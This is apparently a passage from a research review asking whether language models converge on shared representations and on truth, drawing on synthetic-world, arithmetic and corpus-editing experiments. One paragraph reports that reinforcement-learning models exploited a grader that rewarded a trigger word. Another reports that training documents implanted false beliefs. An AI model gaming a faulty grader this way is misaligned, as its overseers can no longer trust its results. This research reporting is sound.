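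Luo and colleagues' test of historical knowledge comes closer to measuring agreement. They asked Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite about the events in their collection, kept the 1,744 questions for which it gave the right year and showed knowledge of the event, and then asked the old models the same questions. Since Gemini had answered all of them correctly, an old model's accuracy is also the rate at which it agreed with Gemini. For events up to its cutoff, the chat version of Talkie gave the right year and correct details on 34.5% of the questions, and the best version of TypewriterLM did so on 6.2%. These rates are low partly because the models are poor at answering questions of any kind. Talkie scored only 2.9% before post-training. The test also can't reveal shared errors, because it excludes every question that Gemini got wrong.

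In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) had Talkie and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 complete the same 12 statements on moral questions, including one about a married woman who takes a paid job although her husband can support the household. The subjects of the experiment were 240 people, who each tried to predict one model's verdicts and reasons, and rated how much people a century ago valued being kind, honest and good. On a seven-point scale, that rating fell from 5.49 to 4.66 among those who predicted Talkie's answers, and from 5.54 to 5.39 among those who predicted GPT-5.5's. Talkie's verdicts evidently surprised people more, but we can't tell from this how often the two models gave the same verdict.

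The chat version of Talkie is also less independent of modern models than its corpus suggests. Levine and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge its replies during post-training, then trained it further on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. If this version agrees with a modern assistant, the agreement could come from Claude's influence on its training. The version without post-training avoids that problem.

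### What agreement across a century would mean

Authors in 1930 couldn't read the web, but the web contains copies of old books, and people who write for it have read such books or repeat what others took from them. Talkie and its twin could therefore share a misconception that writers have passed down for generations. The world has also changed since 1930, so a fair comparison needs questions whose answers have stayed the same.

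The most useful questions would be about claims that people have since corrected. In the 1920s, biologists came to believe that human cells have 48 chromosomes, and they settled on 46 only in 1956. If Talkie answered 48 and its twin 46, they would disagree because the text had changed, since the actual number of chromosomes stayed the same. If they agreed on claims that nobody has had to correct, the cause could be either the facts themselves or the books that have kept repeating them.

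Problems that no old text discusses avoid this difficulty. Levine and colleagues gave models trained on text from before 1931 a few examples of programs in Python, a modern programming language, and asked them to write new ones. One prompt included a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet. Talkie wrote the correct decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. A modern model could give the same answer after seeing thousands of similar programs, but Talkie's training text should have contained none. The match would then come from the logic of the task and the example in the prompt. So far this works only for very simple problems. Every correct program was a single line or a small change to one of the examples.

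## Do models trained on different views of one synthetic world converge?

Corpora from different languages or centuries can still repeat the same claims. An experimenter who invents a world and writes all the text about it can prevent this. The experimenter also knows the facts of that world and can check whether two models that agree have both learned them.

### Separating the world, the data and the model

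In Park's city experiments, an experimenter can change the world, the data or the model without changing the other two, which is hard to do with real text. The world is a set of cities, each with a hidden position $z_i$. The data are lines of text that a task $T$ produces from those positions. For two cities $i$ and $j$, the line gives only the answer $y=T(z_i,z_j)$. The model is a network that learns to predict such lines.

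Park multiplied the longitudes and latitudes of the 5,075 cities by ten and treated the results as points on a flat map. The cities' code numbers are random, so they give no clue to where a city is. A typical line of training text is

`dist(c_0865,c_4879)=769`

which means that the two cities are 769 units, or 76.9 degrees, apart on the flat map. Distance is one of seven tasks. The last column of the table follows from elementary geometry and lists ways to redraw the map without changing any answer.

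| Task | Question | Changes to the map that leave the answers the same |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | How far apart are two cities? | Shifting, rotating or mirroring |
| Perimeter | How long is the outline that joins several cities? | Shifting, rotating or mirroring |
| Angle | What angle do three cities form? | Shifting, rotating, mirroring or enlarging |
| Compass | In which of eight directions does one city lie from another? | Shifting or enlarging |
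| Triangle area | How large is the triangle between three cities? | Shifting, rotating, mirroring, or stretching one way while squeezing the other |
| Inside | Does a city lie within the area that other cities enclose? | All of the above, and stretching in any direction |
| Crossing | Do two lines between cities cross? | All of the above, and stretching in any direction |

A corpus of distances between cities and a corpus of compass directions between them share no claims. If models trained separately on the two still place the cities in the same locations, they must have derived those locations from different evidence.

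### From one task to three

Park first trained small transformers on one task each, with a million lines per task. In every model that learned its task, a linear formula could recover the cities' coordinates from the representations. But the arrangement of the cities in those representations differed visibly between tasks. The cities formed threads in distance models, a sheet in angle models, and clusters in compass models. CKA between models trained on different tasks was as low as 0.48, and even models trained on the same task from different seeds could differ considerably.

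Models trained on two tasks were much more alike, with an average CKA above 0.84 for every two task combinations that Park compared in detail. The most informative comparisons are between models with no task in common, such as one trained on distance and triangle area and another trained on inside and perimeter. CKA between such models averaged about 0.85 in the later layers, and training each model on three tasks gave about the same result. Models trained on the same two tasks with different seeds averaged at least 0.89, so replacing both tasks reduced agreement only slightly more than changing the seed.

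This is controlled evidence for one of the reasons Huh and colleagues gave for the Platonic representation hypothesis, that fewer representations work for many tasks than for one. Longer training doesn't explain the result, because every run processed 42 million lines. But models trained on two tasks saw twice as many different lines, each half as often. Training single-task models on two million different lines would show whether some of the effect comes from the extra lines.

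Missing information can't fully explain why the single-task models differed, either. Distances alone determine the map except for its position, rotation and mirror image, none of which affects CKA, yet the models trained on distances were the least like the others. *Multi-Task Pretraining Drives Representational Convergence*, which describes the same kind of experiment, proposes that all the models contain a map of the cities, but that in single-task models other patterns account for more of the variation between representations. Training on several tasks increases the map's share of that variation until it is the largest. Since CKA depends mostly on the patterns that vary most, two models can have a low score even though both represent the cities' locations.

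A CKA of 0.85 also needs a baseline, because the untrained models that Usama and Chang compared scored just as high. The crossing task provides a rough one. Models trained only on crossing never learned to solve it, although models trained on crossing and any other task did. The crossing-only models had a CKA close to zero with the other models, so in this experiment a shared design didn't produce high scores by itself.

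The experiment leaves much untested. Its world has only two dimensions, and every line about it is true, whereas real corpora contain errors. Park also used only one network design, and another kind of network might form a different map.

### Adding cities to a finished map

Developers often train a finished model further on new text. To imitate this, Park took a model that had learned all seven tasks and trained it on 100,000 lines about 100 invented cities in the Atlantic Ocean, collectively named Atlantis. When the lines were about angles, the model could use the new cities in the other tasks too, but when they were about distances, it could use them only for distances.

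Several combinations that included distance did worse than one of their two tasks alone, even though lines about a second task should help or at least do no harm. Park then fitted the formula for reading coordinates on 4,000 ordinary cities and applied it to Atlantis. The errors were nearly ten times as large when the new lines included distances. A model trained with Atlantis from the start placed these cities as accurately as any others, so their location didn't cause the larger errors.

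Two models could therefore start with the same map and still represent a new city differently if they learn about it from different kinds of true statements.

### Other network designs

Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025), in *When do neural networks learn world models?*, prove that networks that favour simple solutions can recover the hidden variables behind their data when trained on several tasks. They also show that this recovery is sensitive to the network's design.

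Experiments with the board game Othello give some evidence that a model's exact design need not matter much. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained GPT-2, T5, Llama 2 and four other language models to predict the next move from the moves so far, without showing them the board. After a linear map aligned two models' representations, both represented the same stage of a game very similarly. However, all seven models are transformers trained on the same games, so the test varies the design only a little and doesn't vary the data.

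In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained networks, called predictors, to predict how a simulated scene, such as a maze or a piece of rope, changes after an action. Each predictor received the scene through a ready-made image model that stayed fixed during training. The predictors had the same design and learned from the same events, but the image models gave them different views.

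Predictors that used the transformer-based image models SigLIP and MAE grew more similar to a reference predictor during training, as measured by neighbour overlap. The overlap usually fell at the start of training before it recovered, so the predictors hadn't simply inherited the similarity from the image models. A predictor that used ResNet, an older non-transformer design, stayed far from the reference and performed badly in most of the scenes. It had the lowest overlap even in the maze, where it succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 72% for one of the transformer-based predictors.

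Li and colleagues also used a small trained adapter to join the first half of one predictor to the second half of another. In the maze, the joined predictors succeeded 72% to 90% of the time. In a scene with a wall, success ranged from 0% to 64%, so predictors of the same world are not always interchangeable.

### Varying how much two languages share

If models agree only because of their design, it shouldn't matter how much their corpora have in common. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (Doshi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) varied this overlap with invented languages. A sentence starts as one hidden symbol, which a rule expands into two. Each of these expands again, and after four rounds the sentence has 16 visible symbols. Two languages share the rules for the early rounds, which stand for meaning, but have different rules and symbols for the later ones, which stand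 for grammar and vocabulary. A sentence and its translation come from the same early choices.

The researchers trained one transformer on each language. In the middle layers, both transformers placed translated sentences in similar neighbourhoods, although the languages had no visible symbols in common. The match was strongest when the languages shared three of the four rounds and weakest when they shared one. The design was the same throughout, so it can't explain this difference.

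This result is evidence that shared content, rather than shared design, explains the convergence. Comparisons between real languages can't provide that evidence. But this invented world consists only of rules for producing sentences, so the shared rules could stand for either facts or habits of writing.

### Why addition leaves the numbers undetermined

Models can describe the same world correctly and still have no basis for matching its parts. Riemenschneider and Frank (2026), in *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, demonstrated this with arithmetic modulo 113, in which numbers wrap round after 112 as hours do on a clock. They trained small transformers on two languages at once. Each language had its own symbols for the numbers, and no line of training text mixed the two sets. They tested whether a network would represent "seven" the same way in both languages.

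Sums alone can't settle which symbols correspond. The problem already appears with just five numbers, where $1+3=4$ and $3+4=2$. Suppose someone replaces every number with its double, again wrapping round:

| Number | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 0 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

Then $1+3=4$ becomes $2+1=3$, and $3+4=2$ becomes $1+3=4$. Both are still true, and so is every other sum. A learner who had seen all the sums in an unknown language could not tell whether a particular symbol meant 1 or 2.

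The same ambiguity affects representations. One way for a network to add is to place the numbers round a circle and rotate. It can place them in the order 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, or double each number's position, which gives the order 0, 3, 1, 4, 2. If one model used the first order and another used the second, they would answer every question identically. But no number would have a neighbour in common between the two circles, so the models' neighbour overlap would be 0. Their CKA would also be 0. Trained networks combine several circles, so the mismatch in practice could be smaller.

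Riemenschneider and Frank work out every such relabelling. Their networks use separate parameters for numbers in questions and numbers in answers, so the two can change differently. Let $\sigma$ relabel the numbers in questions and $\tau$ the answers. An operation $f$ stays correct if

$$\tau(f(a,b))=f(\sigma(a),\sigma(b))\quad\text{for all } a,b.$$

For addition, the solutions are

$$\sigma(x)=kx+\delta,\qquad \tau(x)=kx+2\delta,$$

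where $k$ is any number except 0 and $\delta$ is any number. They work because $(ka+\delta)+(kb+\delta)=k(a+b)+2\delta$. With 113 numbers there are $113\times112=12{,}656$ of them, and no answer keeps its meaning under all of them.

### Breaking the symmetry

Other operations rule out some or all of these relabellings. In subtraction $\delta$ cancels, so the answer 0 always remains 0, but the other answers can still change places. Taking the larger of two numbers rules them all out. In the example with five numbers, the larger of 1 and 3 is 3, but doubling turns this into the false statement that the larger of 2 and 1 is 1.

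Riemenschneider and Frank trained networks on five combinations of operations. For each combination, they analysed 20 networks, all of which answered at least 98% of unseen questions correctly in both languages. They then asked the networks questions in one language and read the answers from the other language's symbols. Guessing would be right 0.9% of the time.

| Training | Answers that the data determine | Overlap of answer directions | Similarity of matching answers | Correct in the other language | Correct when the answer is 0 |
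|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | None | 0.944 | 0.015 | 1.1% | 1.6% |
| Addition under two names | None | 0.928 | 0.003 | 1.2% | 5.5% |
| Subtraction | 0 | 0.889 | -0.008 | 1.8% | 77.5% |
| Addition and subtraction | 0 | 0.855 | 0.039 | 1.2% | 65.8% |
| Addition and larger number | All | 0.924 | 0.843 | 12.5% | 27.3% |

The third column measures how much the directions used to represent answers in the two languages overlap, with about 0.21 expected by chance. The overlap was high in every case, and the networks depended on it. In networks trained on addition, removing the directions used for one language lowered accuracy in the other by 98.9 percentage points. Although the two languages shared these directions, their representations of the same answer were no more alike than unrelated ones.

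Which numbers matched depended on which ones the operations determined. Training on addition under a second name changed almost nothing, so extra training didn't cause the matching. With subtraction, zero matched but little else did. With the larger-number task, all matching answers became similar, and this carried over to a new task. A classifier that learned to recognise sums equal to 1 in one language was right 77% of the time in the other. For networks trained only on addition, the figure was 49%, about the same as guessing (50%).

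A shared world can therefore explain a match only where the data allow just one solution. The experiment used one network for both languages, so it doesn't measure agreement between separately trained models. But the ambiguity comes from the data, so it would also arise for separate models trained on the same sums.

But a single solution doesn't guarantee a match. The larger-number task determines every answer, yet reading from the other language's symbols worked only 12.5% of the time. Similarly, when Doshi and colleagues trained one model on two of their invented languages, it used the same directions for both only if some training sentences mixed the languages. The rules the languages shared were random and probably had no symmetry like that of addition, so presumably only one way of matching the languages fit the rules.

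A network's design can also remove an ambiguity that the data leave. Within each language, Riemenschneider and Frank used the same parameters for a number in a question and in an answer, which forces $\delta$ to be 0. Networks trained only on addition then gave the right answer in the other language 85.6% of the time when that answer was zero, and 1.3% of the time otherwise.

### Agreement where the data allow two theories

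Models built alike can even agree on a choice that the data don't determine. In *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?*, Fu, Liu and Tegmark (2025) trained networks with many different seeds to predict simulated motion. Physicists can derive such motion from either the Hamiltonian or the Lagrangian, which in simple cases are kinetic plus potential energy and kinetic minus potential energy, respectively. For a weight on a spring, both give the correct acceleration, which in suitable units is $-x$ when the weight is at distance $x$ from its rest position. The networks had to learn a function of this general kind and could combine its derivatives in 172 ways, so they could use either theory.

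Fu and colleagues classified each network by whether its function was closer to a sum or a difference of the two energies. When they trained the networks on only the spring or only a pendulum, more than 90% learned something like the Hamiltonian, which is the sum. The data didn't require this, so the preference presumably came from how the researchers built and trained the networks.

When the networks also had to explain harder systems, including a planet's orbit and a spring that obeys relativity, they mostly switched to the Lagrangian. One likely reason is that the data gave positions and velocities, which the Lagrangian can use directly, while the Hamiltonian needs momentum. The theory that nearly all the networks chose for the simple systems was therefore not a reliable predictor of the one that worked for every system.

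## Do models prefer the truth when their corpus also contains errors?

Every line about Park's cities was true, but people who write about the real world contradict one another. If two models trained on contradictory text both give the correct answer, something must have favoured that answer. The simplest explanation is that it was more common in the text. An experimenter can rule this out by making right and wrong answers equally frequent. A model that only copies frequencies would then give each equally often, so if a model still favours the right answer, there must be another cause.

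### One right and one wrong solution to every problem

Krestnikov trained small transformers from scratch on 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appears twice, once with a correct step-by-step solution and once with a wrong one. The corpora differ in the kind of error, as in the problem of simplifying $3(2x+5)-4x$:

| Kind of solution | Working | Answer |
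|---|---|---|
| Correct | $3(2x+5)=6x+15$ | $2x+15$ |
| Random error | An arbitrary slip in one step, here $6x+15-4x=2x+11$ | $2x+11$ |
| Coherent error | A false rule that applies to every such problem, here $a(b+c)=ab+c$, so $3(2x+5)=6x+5$ | $2x+5$ |

A model that has learned the false rule can work out the coherent error for a new problem, just as it can work out the correct answer, but it can't work out a random error.

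### Counting every possible wrong answer

One test is to give the model both solutions and check which one it assigns a higher probability. Krestnikov originally relied on this test, but the latest version of the paper shows that the test can indicate a preference for truth where none exists.

Suppose half of all solutions to a problem are wrong, and the error can take ten equally common forms. A model that merely copies these frequencies gives the correct solution a probability of 0.5 and each wrong one 0.05, so it ranks the correct solution higher in every pairwise comparison. A coherent error produces only one wrong solution, so the correct and wrong solutions each get a probability of 0.5, and the model ranks the correct one higher in about half of its comparisons. Pairwise scores would therefore differ between random and coherent errors even if models never preferred the truth.

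Krestnikov's remedy is to add up the probabilities of all the wrong solutions that the error-making program could have produced:

$$\text{summed share}=\frac{p(\text{correct})}{p(\text{correct})+\sum_k p(\text{wrong}_k)}.$$

In the example this is $0.5/(0.5+10\times0.05)=0.5$. The null is one half however many forms the error can take.

The summed share is too low for models that are bad at mathematics, whatever they prefer, because they spread their probability over many plausible answers, only one of which is correct. To measure this bias, Krestnikov trained models on a similar corpus with no wrong solutions, where the share should be 100%. The share was 99.7% at 86 million parameters but only 64.1% at 3.5 million. A share above one half is therefore evidence that a model prefers the truth, but a share below one half may only reflect poor mathematics.

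### Random errors and coherent errors

The table gives results for four model sizes. In the single-solution corpus, each problem appears with either a correct or a wrong solution, but not both.

| | 3.5 million parameters | 12 million | 26 million | 86 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both solutions, random errors: pairwise comparisons won | 72% | 84% | 89% | 87% |
| Both solutions, random errors: summed share | 18.6% | 31.6% | 44.1% | 59.0% |
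| Single solutions, random errors: summed share | 50.2% | 57.6% | 59.0% | 59.4% |
| Single solutions, coherent errors: summed share | 47.3% | 49.2% | 50.0% | 50.1% |

When each problem appeared with both solutions, only the largest models preferred the truth to random errors. Their preference was modest, with the correct solution holding 59.0% of the probability, nine percentage points above the null, although the pairwise score of 87% makes it look much stronger. When each problem appeared with only one solution, models already preferred the truth at 12 million parameters. The results from the two corpora agree only at the largest size, but the bias of the summed share could be hiding a small preference in smaller models.

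Coherent errors removed the preference. When each problem appeared with both solutions, models preferred the correct one between 43.5% and 48.8% of the time, depending on model size. The slight lean toward false solutions may partly reflect their length, since they were about half a token shorter on average and shorter text tends to get a higher probability. Among solutions of equal length, the range was 46.7% to 49.3%.

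Random and coherent errors also differ in how much their frequency matters. In one test at 86 million parameters, each problem had one correct solution and four random errors. The correct solution received 36.1% of the probability, well above its 20% share of the corpus. With coherent errors, the smallest models preferred the more common solution. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the models preferred the false solution in 72% of comparisons, and when 80% did, they preferred it in 90%. Pairwise scores are reliable here because there is only one wrong solution.

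One false rule, which needed just one stored number, is an exception. Krestnikov tested it in a corpus built differently from the others, and models of all four sizes preferred the correct answer between 55.6% and 63.0% of the time. Whether a model resists a falsehood evidently depends on more than how consistent the falsehood is, but the paper leaves open which property of this rule made models prefer the truth.

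### Two failed tests of a compression mechanism

The first version of the paper explained the results by compression. A model that predicts text well can be used to store that text in less space, so training favours whatever makes the text compact. One short rule covers all the correct solutions, while each random error has to be stored separately. A coherent false rule is about as short as the true one, so training should favour neither. On this account, the preference for truth should grow as the false system becomes more complicated.

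Krestnikov has withdrawn this claim because two experiments designed to support it failed when scored by summed share instead of pairwise. In one, the wrong solution to each problem followed one of several false rules, chosen at random. The models had 3.5 million parameters.

| Number of false rules | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparisons won | 47% | 78% | 83% | 85% | 88% |
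| Summed share | 47.9% | 47.8% | 41.8% | 41.9% | 38.7% |

The models gave the truth the same share of the probability with two false rules as with one. With two, they split the rest between two wrong answers. Each wrong answer therefore became less probable, which made the models appear to strongly prefer the truth.

The other experiment made a single false rule longer by giving it a table of 1, 4, 16 or 64 numbers to store. At 86 million parameters, the correct answer's share, measured against only the wrong answer that appears in the corpus, rose from 55.6% with the smallest table to 71.8% with the largest. Its summed share was 55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3% for the four table sizes, so a longer rule didn't strengthen the preference for the correct answer. The contrast between random and coherent errors still holds, and compression might still explain it, but these experiments don't measure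 compression.

### Errors that a model can learn to predict

Krestnikov more recently proposed that the predictability of the errors matters. To test this, he kept the set of possible wrong answers fixed and changed only the rule for choosing among them. The wrong answer to a product $ab$ was $ab$ plus one of ten fixed numbers, and digits in the problem determined which one. A model can learn the choice if it depends on, for example, the last digit of one factor, but learning it is harder if it depends on the last digits of two or three numbers. In a further version, the choice depended on all the numbers in the problem and the set of wrong answers was larger, and no model learned it.

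These models had between 418 million and 3.08 billion parameters and answered problems that weren't in their training text. The shares come from solutions of equal length.

| How the corpus chose the wrong answer | Summed share at 474 million parameters | Summed share at 3.08 billion |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 54.9% | 56.6% |
| From all the numbers (never learned) | 54.8% | 54.6% |
| From three last digits | 48.8% | Not tested |
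| From two last digits | 49.2% | Not tested |
| From one last digit | 43.4% | 43.7% |
| One false rule for all problems | 49.9% | 49.3% |
| No wrong answers in the corpus | 97.2% | 99.0% |

The correct answer's share was more than half when models couldn't predict the error and less than half when they could most easily learn the choice. The pattern was the same at the intermediate sizes, so a sevenfold increase in parameters didn't restore the preference for truth.

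The 43.4% is harder to interpret than the other results. The correct answer still had 65.1% of the probability when compared with only the wrong answer that the digit selects. Together, the two figures imply that the correct answer had roughly 43% of the total probability, the selected wrong answer 23%, and all the other wrong answers 33%. A model that had fully learned which wrong answer the digit selects would give the others almost no probability, so these models had learned it only partly. Krestnikov can't tell whether the correct answer lost probability because the models moved towards the false system or because they became less sure of the correct answer.

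The preference for truth at these sizes may also depend on the network's architecture. The larger models use the Qwen3 architecture. A model with the older GPT-2 architecture and nearly as many parameters as the smallest of them reached only 51.2% accuracy against random errors, too close to 50% to count as a preference.

### Wikipedia paragraphs with swapped names

Mathematics has unusually strict rules, so Krestnikov repeated the comparison on 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs, half of them altered. The coherent errors were consistent swaps, such as "Japan" for "France", while the random errors replaced each name or number with an arbitrary one of the same kind.

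When the replacements were consistent, models with 3.5 to 86 million parameters gave the true version of a new paragraph the higher probability in 45.9% to 48.7% of pairs. Each paragraph had only one false version, so chance would give 50%, and the models again showed no preference for the truth. However, most of the altered paragraphs were longer than the originals, and very few pairs had equal lengths.

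With random replacements, the true version won 69.5% to 71.5% of the time. The first version of the paper took this as evidence that models filter out random errors in ordinary language. But a paragraph typically has eight places to alter, and each could receive many names, so the true version would win nearly 100% of comparisons even if the model only copied frequencies. A score of about 70% is well below that baseline, so it doesn't demonstrate a preference for the truth.

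The summed share can't show whether models in this experiment prefer the truth, because even paragraphs with a single name have about 2,760 possible false versions. An 86-million-parameter model trained on unaltered Wikipedia put only 5.6% of the summed probability on the true version, even though it had never trained on a false one. The evidence that models prefer the truth to random errors therefore comes only from mathematics.

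### How scattered errors lose the vote

A model can give true answers without preferring the truth in Krestnikov's sense. Users usually see only one answer. If that is always the model's most probable answer, the truth only needs to be more common than each wrong answer, and it can be less common than all of them together.

*Transcendence* (2024) proves a simple case. With probability $\rho$, an expert chooses at random among $n$ answers, and otherwise the expert is right. If only one answer is correct, its probability is $1-\rho+\rho/n$, and each wrong answer has probability $\rho/n$. The correct answer is the most probable for any $\rho$ below 1, so a model that copies the expert's probabilities and always picks the most probable answer is never wrong.

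In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this with invented facts. They simulated 100 experts, each of whom knew 20% of the facts and had a separately drawn set of wrong beliefs about the rest. They then trained GPT-2 on paragraphs by all the experts. The model was right more than 80% of the time when it gave its most probable answer. When it drew answers in proportion to their probabilities, its accuracy stayed close to the experts' 20%. The model had roughly copied how often each answer appeared in its training data, and the higher accuracy came from choosing the most probable answer. This independently supports Krestnikov's warning about pairwise scores.

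Models can also learn a correct rule from training data that is mostly wrong, but fail to use it in their answers. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained two-layer networks on addition modulo 113 and replaced up to 80% of the training answers with random wrong ones. The networks memorised many of these errors, which reduced their accuracy on new sums. The researchers then kept only the strongest wave pattern in each neuron's parameters, since the known solution to this task consists of such waves. The filtered networks answered new sums almost perfectly. Even with 80% errors, 20% of the training answers followed the correct rule, while any particular wrong answer to a sum had a probability of only about 0.7%.

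Whether models learn the rule or the errors first seems to depend on the set-up. In *Reason to Rote* (2025), language models trained on arithmetic with some wrong answers learned the rule first. For a while they gave correct answers even to the training problems whose stated answers were wrong, and they memorised the errors later. Liu and Lu's networks fitted the wrong answers slightly sooner than the correct ones at the very start of training. Two models could therefore share a rule internally but give different answers if they had memorised different errors.

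### Clues other than frequency

Krestnikov's corpora give models few clues about which solutions to trust, but ordinary text contains many. One is that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, which Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) studied in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*. A model that can tell whether the preceding text is true can better predict whether the next statement will be. A single-layer transformer learned to separate true from false statements in this way. The researchers also found that Llama-3-8B gave the correct answer a lower probability after two false sentences than after two true ones. The same ability helps a model continue a false text with another falsehood, so separating true from false doesn't amount to preferring the truth.

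The source of a statement can also affect how much a model learns from it. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023) used one tag to mark definitions that fitted the rest of the training text and another to mark those that did not. When the model later trained on new definitions, it learned more from those with the reliable tag. This could help a model reject even a coherent error if the error comes from recognisably unreliable sources. But models can also rely on superficial clues. In *Formality is Favored* (2024), models trained on invented biographies that contradicted each other tended to prefer the more formally written version. If many models share that preference, they could agree on a falsehood because it is written formally.

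A false rule may also conflict with other material in the corpus. When Krestnikov added calculations that check a result in a different way, the truth's score in pairwise comparisons rose from 47.2% to 70.9% at 3.5 million parameters and from 51.4% to 60.5% at 86 million. This fits the idea that the rest of a corpus can expose a consistent falsehood. However, Krestnikov measured only pairwise scores here, and that measure proved misleading elsewhere.

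For real corpora, the best evidence comes from Olmo 3, whose developers released versions saved throughout training. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave these versions examples of obviously true and obviously false claims, labelled as such. They then asked about common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as the fact that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. As training progressed, the models repeatedly switched between judging what was true and judging what sounded true. On a related arithmetic test, the 32-billion-parameter model went from 81% correct to 0% and back to 82% within 40 billion tokens of training. The labels fit both "is true" and "sounds true", so a wrong answer doesn't prove that a model lacks the fact. Whether two such models agree on a misconception could depend on when their training stopped.

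The consistency of errors also matters in post-training. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in which an automatic grader wrongly rewards answers that contain a trigger, such as the word "python". When the grader made this mistake every time, training collapsed. At 80%, training was much slower, and at 50% the model no longer exploited the mistake. Models trained with the same faulty grader could acquire the same fault, even if they shared no pretraining text.

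### From preference in one model to agreement between two

Krestnikov measured what each model prefers, not whether models agree with each other, so any conclusion about agreement is an inference. This inference is easiest to see with models that only copy frequencies.

Suppose half the documents about a question give the right answer and the rest are split evenly among ten wrong ones. Two models that always give their most probable answer will both be right, even if they share no training documents. If they instead draw answers in proportion to the probabilities, they will match only $0.5^2+10\times0.05^2=27.5\%$ of the time, so much of the agreement comes from choosing the top answer.

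If all the wrong documents repeat the same falsehood and make up 60% of both corpora, two models that give their most probable answer will agree on the falsehood. Krestnikov's smallest models preferred the false solution 72% of the time with that mixture. If two of them chose independently, they would both choose the falsehood for 52% of the problems and the truth for 8%. Real models' choices probably aren't independent, because some problems are harder than others.

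Models could therefore agree on the truth where errors are scattered and on a falsehood where errors are consistent. Both kinds of agreement could persist if the models were trained on different documents, but only agreement on the truth depends on the facts. Similarly, people who measure a mountain make different mistakes, but their figures cluster around its actual height because they are all measuring the same mountain.

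Mistakes in separate documents aren't always independent. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026), which examines scientific data collected from published papers, gives the examples of a unit that readers of every paper misinterpret in the same way and a wrong value passed along a chain of citations. Once such an error is in the majority, no purely statistical method can distinguish it from the truth. Detecting it requires knowing where the values came from or what physical laws they must obey. Adding more models trained on the same values wouldn't help, since they would probably agree on the error too.

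The inference still needs a direct test. Krestnikov trained several models with different seeds on most of these corpora, so a researcher could compare their answers to each problem and count how often they agree on the truth and on the same falsehood. A stronger test would train each model on its own set of problems and errors, with all the models learning the same false rule in one condition and different false rules in another. If the models agreed on falsehoods only when they had learned the same rule, the shared claims would be the cause, since the corpora would have no documents in common.

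## Does agreement change when documents are added, removed or altered?

If two models agree on a fact because of certain documents, changing those documents in one model's training data should end the agreement. Krestnikov wrote corpora that contained errors from the start. Researchers can also take a real corpus, edit only the text about chosen facts, and check whether the model's answer changes when the world, the model's design and the seed stay the same. Most of these experiments have examined only one model's answers, but a test of agreement also has to compare them with a second model's.

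### How to edit a corpus and repeat the training

Nadkarni and colleagues edited the corpus of OLMo 2, an open model whose developers published its training text in the original order, together with checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. They used the versions with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. For a fact such as Athens being the capital of Greece, the procedure is as follows:

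1. Find the checkpoint at which the model first gives the right answer and then keeps giving it.
2. Search the text from just before that checkpoint for documents that mention both Greece and Athens.
3. Replace those documents with unrelated ones of the same length.
4. Go back to the previous checkpoint and train on the edited text, with everything else in the same order.
5. Compare the result with an unedited twin, both on the chosen facts and on unrelated ones.

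The twin is necessary because training is slightly random, even from the same starting point and on the same text. The researchers attribute this to splitting the work across many processors. In one set of tests, they chose exam questions that the model had just learned, so its original accuracy on them was 100%. Unedited twins answered only 78% to 90% correctly. Without the twins, this loss would have looked like an effect of the edit.

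### What removing and adding documents did

For simple facts, such as capitals and the makers of products, the researchers first replaced the documents that mentioned both names in a fact, which were at most 4.7% of all documents. Accuracy fell but stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above the score for always giving the most common answer. Replacing every document that mentioned either name suppressed learning completely, but required replacing 17% to 44% of the documents. Accuracy on unrelated facts barely changed.

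Exam questions can seldom be reduced to two names, so the researchers used search methods to find relevant documents. One method, BM25, ranks documents by the words they share with the question and its answer. The researchers replaced the 1,000 highest-ranking documents for each question. In a separate experiment, they took questions the model would otherwise learn only in the next stretch of training and moved the relevant documents earlier.

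| Question set and model size | Removing: unedited twin | Removing: edited | Adding: unedited twin | Adding: edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, 1 billion | 89.8% | 76.0% | 21.3% | 29.1% |
| MMLU, 7 billion | 84.8% | 46.8% | 13.6% | 53.7% |
| OpenBookQA, 1 billion | 88.7% | 70.2% | 15.2% | 22.7% |
| OpenBookQA, 7 billion | 78.0% | 65.3% | 14.9% | 34.5% |
| SciQ, 1 billion | 89.8% | 48.3% | 20.4% | 47.1% |
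| SciQ, 7 billion | 80.6% | 50.6% | 11.9% | 59.4% |

Every edit moved accuracy in the expected direction, but none had a complete effect. With documents removed, the models still did much better than the 25% that guessing would give on four-option questions. Adding documents didn't guarantee learning either. The smaller model's scores of 22.7% and 29.1% were close to guessing, and the twins scored lower only because the researchers had picked questions that the model still got wrong.

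Smaller alterations can also change how models behave. The researchers swapped the gender of pronouns in documents that mention stereotyped professions, which changed less than 1% of the tokens, and the models became less biased in deciding whom a pronoun refers to.

All these edits cover short stretches of early training. A model that failed to learn a fact in one stretch could presumably learn it later from other documents, so the results don't show what a finished model would answer.

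Added documents can change a model's answers even when they are labelled as false. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes models trained on documents with notices saying they were false. The models could identify the documents as false when asked, but training still shifted their answers towards the false claims. The notices weakened this effect only for the most egregious claims. Two corpora that both debunk a myth might therefore still lead two models to agree that it is true.

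### Why some facts survive removal

A model may still know a fact after documents stating it are removed because the search missed some of them. In that case, the model is still relying on text that states the answer, and other models may have trained on the same text. If the model instead works the answer out from related facts, two models could agree without having trained on the same statement of it. Only this second case would support the view that models agree because of the world.

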